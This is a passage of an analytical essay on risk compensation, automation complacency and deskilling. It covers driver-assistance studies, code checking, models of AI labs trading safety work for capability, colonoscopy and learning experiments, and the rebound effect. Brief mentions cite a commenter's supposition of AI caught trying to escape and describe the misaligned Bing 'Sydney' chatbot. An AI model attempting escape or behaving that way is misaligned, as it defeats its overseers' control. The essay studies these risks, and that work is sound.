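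*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that drivers choose when to look away. The researchers observed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. When Autopilot detects no force on the steering wheel, it shows a silent reminder, then adds sounds, and finally slows the car and disables itself for the rest of the trip. By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26% more silent reminders per mile than in the first, but 64% fewer that escalated. They also spent more time around the silent reminders looking away from the road with their hands off the wheel.

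These drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. If they had just been drifting off, they would probably have missed more of the later warnings too. The reminders are a noisy measure, though, because the driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the cases with usable video.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which drivers relied too much on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise in San Antonio was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a stationary car that the vehicle in front had just swerved to avoid. The Ford's driver had probably been looking at the navigation screen. Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia,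 at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Its driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. The crashes killed three people, all in the other cars, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

According to the NTSB, Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably couldn't handle stationary cars at night and at motorway speed, and watching for them was the driver's job. To that extent BlueCruise met its specification. But Ford's attention monitor was poorly designed. A brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could repeatedly look away without getting a warning. Two crashes can't show how often drivers do this, or whether BlueCruise causes more crashes than it prevents.

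### Checking code and advice

Programmers make a similar choice whenever an AI system writes code for them, because reading the code uses up some of the time they saved. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. About 73% ran the code and checked its output, and 27% used unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program. People who read less carefully more often reported accepting code that turned out to have bugs (a correlation of −0.53 among 116 people). This doesn't show that careless reading let the bugs through, because more experienced programmers read more carefully and may also be better at spotting bugs.

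The evidence is less clear on whether people check less as they get used to the tools. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, but others were spending more time asking whether code was correct and secure, and overall their work shifted towards verification. Reviewers may be checking less. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which people who repeatedly saw changes proposed by coding agents approved more of them and commented on them less, although the changes may have improved. These findings are compatible, because if an assistant triples the amount of code, a team can spend more hours checking and still give each line less attention.

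Some people, like the pedestrians on painted crossings, check too little because they overestimate their safety. *Waypoint* also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws but rated it as more secure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. Both experiments predate today's coding agents, so the size of these errors may have changed. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites a study in which participants trusted AI-generated advice more than doctors' advice, whether or not the AI was right.

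Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose code has 10 bugs per thousand lines and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. If a better assistant halves the number of bugs to 5 and the reviewer is just as careful, only 1 gets through. If the reviewer now catches 60%, 2 still get through, and the only benefit is the time saved (f is −1 in Evans's formula). If the reviewer catches 40%, 3 get through, and the better assistant has led to worse code. The reviewer may be happy with either of these last two outcomes, but the people who use the software didn't agree to them.

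If people make this kind of trade, they should check more when errors matter more. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this pattern in five experiments summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). People engaged more when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Regular chatbot users describe the same reasoning in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study. They kept using tools that made mistakes because they thought the gains outweighed the likely consequences. One user said that if an error was unlikely and would do little damage, "then sure: it's worth the risk".

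In three experiments, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that people took more risks when a system was more reliable but fewer when it automated more of the task. The drop was apparently because they felt less in control of what happened. A new AI system that is both more reliable and more autonomous could therefore lead its users to take more risks or fewer.

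Much of the complacency in these studies looks like a choice, sometimes based on a false belief about how safe the system is. But the studies measured attention, checking and willingness to take risks, which don't give a value for f. Estimating f would require counting the accidents or bugs that got through and comparing that number with how many there would have been if people had stayed as careful as before.

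### Trammell's model of a developer

Developers can also offset a safety gain by allowing riskier use. In November 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla shareholders the company would let drivers text at the wheel within "a month or two", once it had looked at safety statistics, according to the news site Electrek. A month later Musk said the latest version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software allowed texting, depending on traffic. Drivers still had to supervise the software, and Fortune (2025) reported that the federal road safety regulator was investigating complaints that it had run red lights and swerved into other lanes.

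If Tesla's statistics were sound, the company was trading some extra safety for convenience, but the statistics may have been flawed. In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety claims misleading and warned that they could affect how drivers use the software.

The economist Philip Trammell has a simple model of this kind of decision, with a catastrophe that kills everyone in place of a car crash. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance that everyone survives is

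survival probability = exp(−C/S)

so survival is certain when C is 0, falls as C rises, and improves with more safety work. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k. If not, it is 0. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C by a small amount adds to the payoff if all goes well, but makes survival less likely. As a proportion of what the lab already expects, the gain is 1/(C + k) per unit of C and the loss is 1/S. The lab keeps going until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S, or

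C = S − k

If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing risky and C stays at 0. The table shows what happens when k is 1.

| Safety work (S) | Lab's choice of C | Survival probability | Survival if C were 1 | Lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 3.33 |

If the lab left C at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.78. But the lab triples C, and survival falls to 0.47. In Evans's terms, f is about −1.8. The road studies give no reason to expect nearly so large a backfire from seat belts or brakes.

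The lab's expected payoff goes up, so it hasn't made an error. Anyone who weighed capability against survival as the lab does would welcome the extra safety work, even though it makes catastrophe more likely. People who care less about what the AI can do, but would die in the same catastrophe, are worse off.

The result depends heavily on k, which is how much better the lab considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. Substituting the lab's choice of C into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(−1 + k/S). If k is 0, this is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, as with Wilde's thermostat. If k is positive, the lab starts out cautious because it has something to lose, but k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes the lab less cautious and survival less likely. More safety work would make survival more likely only if k were negative, meaning that the lab considered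 life without the AI worse than a catastrophe. A positive k seems much more likely.

The survival formula is a strong assumption too. It makes risk depend only on the ratio of capability (C) to safety work (S), so twice as much safety work lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk. Trammell compares this to a fall in the price of capability. Some safety work doesn't fit this formula. Work that made a modest system much safer but did little for an ambitious one would give the lab less reason to move to the ambitious one.

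In this model, the lab also knows the true risk and reacts to it immediately. If it believed the safety work was twice as effective as it is, it would choose C = 2S − k. With S at 2 and k at 1, C would be 3 and survival would be only 0.22. A slow reaction would help, because everyone would be safer until the lab caught up. The model also leaves out the lab's own safety work. A real lab might do less of it when outsiders do more, which would offset some of their effort even if C never changed.

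### Developers who are not holding back

The model's most questionable assumption is that the lab can always gain by raising C. Suppose instead that the lab gains nothing from raising C above 1, perhaps because customers wouldn't pay for anything more. With S at 2, C is already 1. Doubling S doesn't lead the lab to raise C further, so survival rises to 0.78 and the safety work has its full effect.

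The main objection to applying the model to AI today is that labs may have no restraint to give up. If they already release the best systems they can build as soon as they can, fear of catastrophe isn't holding them back. Trammell largely agreed that labs were showing little restraint, and did not claim that risk compensation was a large problem in AI. But he expected this could change once labs could build systems with enormous potential benefits and great dangers.

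A higher limit would combine the two results. If C can't exceed 3, survival still falls to 0.47 when S reaches 4, but recovers to 0.69 when S reaches 8. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

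Another objection is that much AI safety work doesn't directly make systems safer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, for example, shows people how risky it is. If the results are worse than the lab expected, it will choose a lower C, which is the opposite of risk compensation. The tests can also help labs agree about the risk, which makes the most optimistic lab less likely to go ahead alone.

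### The dangerous valley

A developer can also take too much risk because it bears only part of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a disaster would ruin the developer too. If it is very well aligned, releasing it is good for nearly everyone. In between, a release can be worth the risk for the developer but not for society, so alignment work that gets a system only that far makes things worse.

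Suppose releasing an AI system would earn the developer $10 billion and benefit society as a whole by $50 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion and society $10 trillion. The developer gains from the release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%. If alignment work cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, the developer goes ahead, and society takes on an expected loss of $500 billion for a benefit of $50 billion. Cutting the chance to 0.4% would make the release worthwhile for both.

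This suggests either finishing the work of making AI safe or changing who decides whether to release a model. Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let a regulator block a release, and strong security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model and deploying it. They still think alignment work should be a priority, and that measures like these can deal with the problem.

Developers can also deploy unsafe AI by accident. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an "uncanny valley" in which AI is aligned well enough to deploy but fails in rare situations that people discover too late. A commenter thought it plausible that companies would deploy even obviously misaligned AI, for instance after catching it trying to escape. If so, the valley matters less, because poor alignment wouldn't have stopped them from deploying it.

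Guest and colleagues also worry about false confidence across society. In 2023 Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. The company could apparently have used existing training methods to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good that Microsoft didn't, because those methods might not work on more powerful systems, and the chatbot's behaviour alerted people to the problem without doing much harm. This is plausible, but early failures help only if they are mild and people learn from them.

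### Competition between speed and safety

Trammell models a lab with no rivals, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

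When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

These firms neglect safety to save time and would do so even if they felt no safer, so this isn't risk compensation. But competition probably makes risk compensation stronger. Like a racing driver, a lab that expects a huge reward for being first has a strong incentive to use added safety to go faster.

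In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. By the same logic, a cheaper safety method could free up money that firms in a crowded race would spend on speed. But in the model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too.

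### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

We can compare these arguments with what one developer did in 2026. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Safeguards in the new model sent some requests to a weaker one.

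In April, Anthropic chose not to sell a model as widely as it could have because of the danger. This is evidence that at least one developer was holding back, which weakens the reply that labs have no restraint to give up. The June release is also consistent with risk compensation, because Anthropic added protection and then deployed a model of that class far more widely, which counts as a higher C.

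However, the order of events doesn't prove that the safeguards led to the release. By June the selected organisations had had time to fix flaws in their software, which would have made a wider release safer even without new safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sell the model. Waiting may also have become less useful. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If other developers were going to catch up that soon, a longer restriction would have gained only a little more time.

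It is also unclear whether the release increased the risk. Trammell's S makes a system safer at every level of capability, whereas Anthropic's safeguards raised C by giving more people access to a powerful model and lowered it by withholding the model's full ability on some requests. Estimating f would require knowing how much hacking Fable 5 made possible and what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. If it would have kept the model restricted, the wider release caused any attacks that got past the safeguards. If it would have released the model in June anyway, the safeguards could only have reduced the harm, and there was no compensation.

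## Loss of skill in people who rely on AI

Loss of skill is a decline in what people can do unaided, or a failure to learn it, because a system does it for them. It differs from automation complacency, which is a lapse of attention. A driver who has stopped watching the road while software steers can look up again, but looking up will not help in a skid if the driver has forgotten how to handle one or never learned.

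In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation erodes operators' skill in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators used to learn how to handle a failing plant by running it by hand on ordinary days. An experienced operator can bring the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Operators usually take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than normal.

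Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who run a plant by hand also know what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Some arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to learn it. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

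Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade as well as mental ones. Later research on pilots, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), suggests that automation leaves manual flying skills largely intact but weakens pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, work out what has failed and decide what to do next. This is bad news for users of language models, because these mostly take over mental work.

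### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge also noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would lack. In medical training, *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "deskilling" (losing a skill through disuse), "never-skilling" (failing to acquire it) and "mis-skilling" (learning a flawed version that looks like the real skill).

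*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes a possible case of mis-skilling in an experiment with people who mark faces in images for a living. Some used a "restrained" AI system, which suggested a face only when its confidence was fairly high and so missed many. Others used a "zealous" one that flagged far more. When they later worked without either system, there were signs of deskilling that depended on which one they had used. One explanation is that users of the restrained system had learned a lower standard of thoroughness from it.

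Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. An expert whose skill has faded may remember doing better, and an employer can compare their work with older records. A trainee has no such record, so researchers need to compare trainees who use AI with trainees who learned without it. Productivity figures won't reveal the problem either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), data on AI adoption capture the use of existing skills much more easily than the formation of new ones. A software company could do well for years because its senior engineers are good at checking AI-written code, while its junior engineers never learn to check it.

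### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known field evidence of this loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the system once they had begun using it regularly. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

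After the clinics introduced the AI system, the examination date randomly determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the AI-assisted procedures and compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

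Critics point out that the two groups of patients differed. For example, 62% were women before the system arrived and 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection and can't explain the result. Unrecorded differences are more worrying. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients entered the unaided group at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or an existing trend could have contributed.

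Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report withdrawal times, or how long doctors spent drawing the colonoscope back out. Doctors do most of their looking during withdrawal, so if they hurried on days without AI, they would have missed adenomas they were still able to recognise.

Another criticism is that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is almost the same as the relative drop in the detection rate, so it fits a loss of skill quite well even though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The results for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, support the criticism better. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, which suggests that they were mostly missing less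 serious growths. However, advanced adenomas are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half in their detection.

The doctors may have started searching less thoroughly. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when a detection system was on, and doctors could carry that habit over to days without one. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills in Endoscopists* (2025) quotes Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion that AI exposure may have "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

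### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

The closest study to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

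| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% range from 24% lower to 12% higher. A drop as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny growths, the Norwegian measure would not have shown it.

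The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so both results could be right if unaided performance drops during regular use and then recovers. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the system while using it. They may have paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on a tool have no reason to lose skill. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, since they were more than a year further into their careers by the last phase. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

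*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection rates in the rooms without AI did not fall over the three years. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, it does harm while in use, without any loss of skill.

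There is even some evidence that AI can help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with a detection system later did better independently than conventionally trained doctors, though the study included only six doctors. Overall, the case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. A temporary drop in skill among doctors who use AI regularly is plausible, but so far the evidence for it comes from one study.

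### Experiments on unaided performance

Experiments can randomly assign people to use AI or not, which avoids many of the problems with the Polish data. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments on 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all 15 problems without AI. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension.

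The table gives results for the three final problems, which nobody had help with. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Cohen's d | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
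| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, the control group lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The effect on solving problems then shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping them was no longer significant.

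The AI group had mostly missed out on practice rather than lost the skill, since fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Some of them also seem to have become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers makes unaided work feel slower and harder. Participants had little reason to push through that feeling, since their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

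How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI, and the sort of person who turns down easy answers may do better anyway. Those who chose not to use the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, although both groups had practised without help.

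*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on the skill people need to check AI-written code. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code, but they did not finish significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67% (d = 0.74), according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

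Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group working. The four people who handed all the coding to the AI were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and did the coding themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own way of using the AI, so the figures are more useful for suggesting future experiments than as estimates.

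Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, influenced how much help people used by deducting points for it. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order by following five logical rules. In the middle part of the experiment, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged, one for a small penalty and the other for a larger one. A third group had no help. When the help was gone, all groups were about equally accurate, but the low-penalty group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help and 87 for the high-penalty group. The best predictor of improvement was the share of their time people had spent thinking before they asked for help. Once Wu and colleagues allowed for this, the number of times people asked made no difference.

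In a 2024 trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, described in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were to attempt data science tasks outside their expertise, and 487 completed the two they received. Those given ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction than those who had only ordinary web resources. Afterwards, both groups did equally well on five technical questions without ChatGPT. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling is an overlooked AI risk, wrongly reports that the ChatGPT group did worse. The ChatGPT group had done work they couldn't have done alone, but had apparently learned no more than the control group. They had also become more likely to think ChatGPT could solve problems that it couldn't, which makes it harder to judge what to check.

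In another randomised experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI on a task did modestly better on follow-up questions without it, and no group did worse. The questions were about the task they had just completed, so participants who had produced a better answer with AI may have had more to draw on.

All of these experiments tested people within hours of using AI, so they provide little evidence about what happens to experts over years and more about whether beginners learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, skill grew more slowly when their practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Perhaps the elite programmers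 used AI to supplement their practice, while others used it as a replacement. However, the link between AI use and slower growth is a correlation, and people who were improving slowly may also have turned to AI more.

### Does the loss matter if the tool is always there?

People who can rely on a tool may not need the skill it replaces. Most drivers can't shoe a horse, for example, and are no worse off for it. Some tools don't weaken the skill at all. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

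How strong this objection is depends partly on how often people have to manage without the tool. Let g be the gain per case when it works and l the loss per case when it doesn't, both compared with people who never had it. If p is the share of cases without it, then

net benefit per case = (1 − p) × g − p × l

The gains and losses balance when

p = g / (g + l)

For colonoscopy, Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points. If we take the Polish result at face value, the rate falls by 6 points when doctors used to AI work without it. AI would then help overall unless doctors had to work without it more than 57% of the time (8/14).

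That may be too generous, because Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some doctors in such trials had already become worse at unaided colonoscopy from using AI on other patients. In the worst case, the doctors would have found adenomas in 42.7% of patients before they ever used AI, and the true gain is 2 points. The balance then falls to 2/8, or 25%. The table shows how many more patients per 1,000 would have an adenoma found than if the doctors had never used AI.

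| Share of colonoscopies without AI | Gain of 8 points, loss of 6 | Gain of 2 points, loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +79 | +19 |
| 10% | +66 | +12 |
| 25% | +45 | 0 |
| 50% | +10 | −20 |
| 57% | 0 | −26 |

Ordinary outages are not much of a worry here, because a hospital would soon drop software that failed a quarter of the time. A more realistic problem is a clinic with AI in only half its rooms, or a doctor who moves to a hospital without it. The gain from AI also varies. Zhou's own hospital tried a detection system and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without. With no gain to offset it, any loss of skill would make the system harmful overall. But a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies found a benefit for doctors of every skill level (reported in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

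The balance is very different when a failure can be disastrous. Suppose automation saves a chemical plant $1,000 on each shift when it works, but the operators' loss of skill adds $1 million to the damage each time it fails. The savings and added damage are equal if the automation fails once in 1,001 shifts, or about once every 11 months at three shifts a day.

Making the tool more reliable usually helps, but less than it seems to, because people get less practice working without it. If failures become ten times rarer, the loss per failure would have to become ten times greater to cancel the benefit. This can't happen in the colonoscopy example, since a detection rate of 28.4% can't fall by 60 points, but it could happen in a plant where an unpractised operator turns a small leak into an explosion.

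This calculation only works if people know when the tool has failed. An AI system can also give a wrong answer while running normally, and then someone needs enough skill to notice. These errors should count towards p, at least where a skilled person would have caught them. This is why Shen and Tamkin's result on finding bugs is worrying. But human checking becomes less valuable as systems improve. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check whether it is doing the job properly. Preserving operators' skill won't help if even a skilled operator can't tell.

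A skill that is useless in daily work can still be worth teaching because people need it to learn other skills. Liu and colleagues note that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can always do fractions for them.

### Ways to preserve skill

Bainbridge's simplest proposal was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Where that isn't possible, they need a simulator. A crude one can teach how a plant generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should also practise general strategies for solving problems. If a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, it may be better to automate the shutdown than to rely on an operator who is out of practice.

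Regular unaided work doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese studies continued to do colonoscopies without AI, yet detection fell in Poland and did not fall in Japan. None of these studies varied how often doctors worked unaided, so a hospital can't use them to decide how much practice is enough.

Another approach is to change the kind of help people get. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), surveyed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), pupils practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a tutoring version that withheld direct answers, or with no AI. Ordinary GPT-4 harmed their later unaided performance, and the tutoring version partly prevented this harm. Because the researchers decided who got which version, this is better evidence than the comparison between people who chose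 hints and people who chose answers. But restricting help doesn't always work better. In another experiment in the same survey, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.13.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest a third option: making help slightly harder to get, so that people try for themselves first. A short delay before each answer might do the same. But users could easily switch to a rival product without the delay, and Liu and colleagues doubt that measures aimed at users will be enough while AI makes it so easy to avoid the effort. An exam without AI gives people a reason to practise even when they have an easier option. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that such tests can also distinguish people who learn with AI from people who only produce good work with it.

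Practising without AI has drawbacks too. Suppose doctors do 10% of colonoscopies without AI, and that this fully preserves their skills. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, they would miss an adenoma in 8 more patients per 1,000. If the system is unavailable for another 1% of colonoscopies, the preserved skill would prevent fewer than one miss per 1,000. Doctors would do better to practise on recorded videos. In the chemical plant, running one shift in 50 by hand would cost an average of $20 per shift, while failures at the break-even rate cost about $1,000 per shift. The practice would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a tenth of those losses.

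## Cheap output and overloaded institutions

AI-written cover letters can leave employers worse off even if applicants don't lose the skill of writing their own. When a tailored letter took an hour, most people wrote one only for a job they wanted and had some chance of getting. This limited the number of letters and made a good one a sign that the applicant was serious. If AI writes the letter in seconds, employers get more letters and learn less from each.

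This is a volume effect, a harm that arises because an action has become so easy that people do far more of it. Nobody has to lie or send anything improper for it to happen. Many institutions have never needed to limit applications, comments or appeals, because the work of writing them kept the numbers down.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power made engines worth installing in more places. Economists now call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect. They measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

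rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Rebound is Evans's f from the road studies with the sign reversed, so a 50% rebound corresponds to an f of −0.5. When rebound exceeds 100%, people use more of the resource than before, as Jevons claimed for coal.

Suppose AI cuts the time to apply for a job from 60 minutes to 20, and an employer spends 5 minutes reading each application.

| Applications sent | Applicant's time | Rebound | Employers' reading time |
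|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without AI | 600 minutes | | 50 minutes |
| 10, with AI | 200 minutes | 0% | 50 minutes |
| 20, with AI | 400 minutes | 50% | 100 minutes |
| 30, with AI | 600 minutes | 100% | 150 minutes |

Jevons's factory owners had to pay for the extra coal they burned, but applicants have little reason to hold back because employers do the reading. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so if everyone sends twice as many applications, the average applicant's chances don't improve, but anyone who sends only as many as before falls behind.

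Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to a recruiting firm's figures reported by Axios (2026). At five minutes per application, reading them takes about 24 hours instead of 8. AI can't account for all of the increase, since the comparison starts almost two years before ChatGPT came out and the number of applications also depends on how many people are looking for work.

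### Why delays grow so quickly

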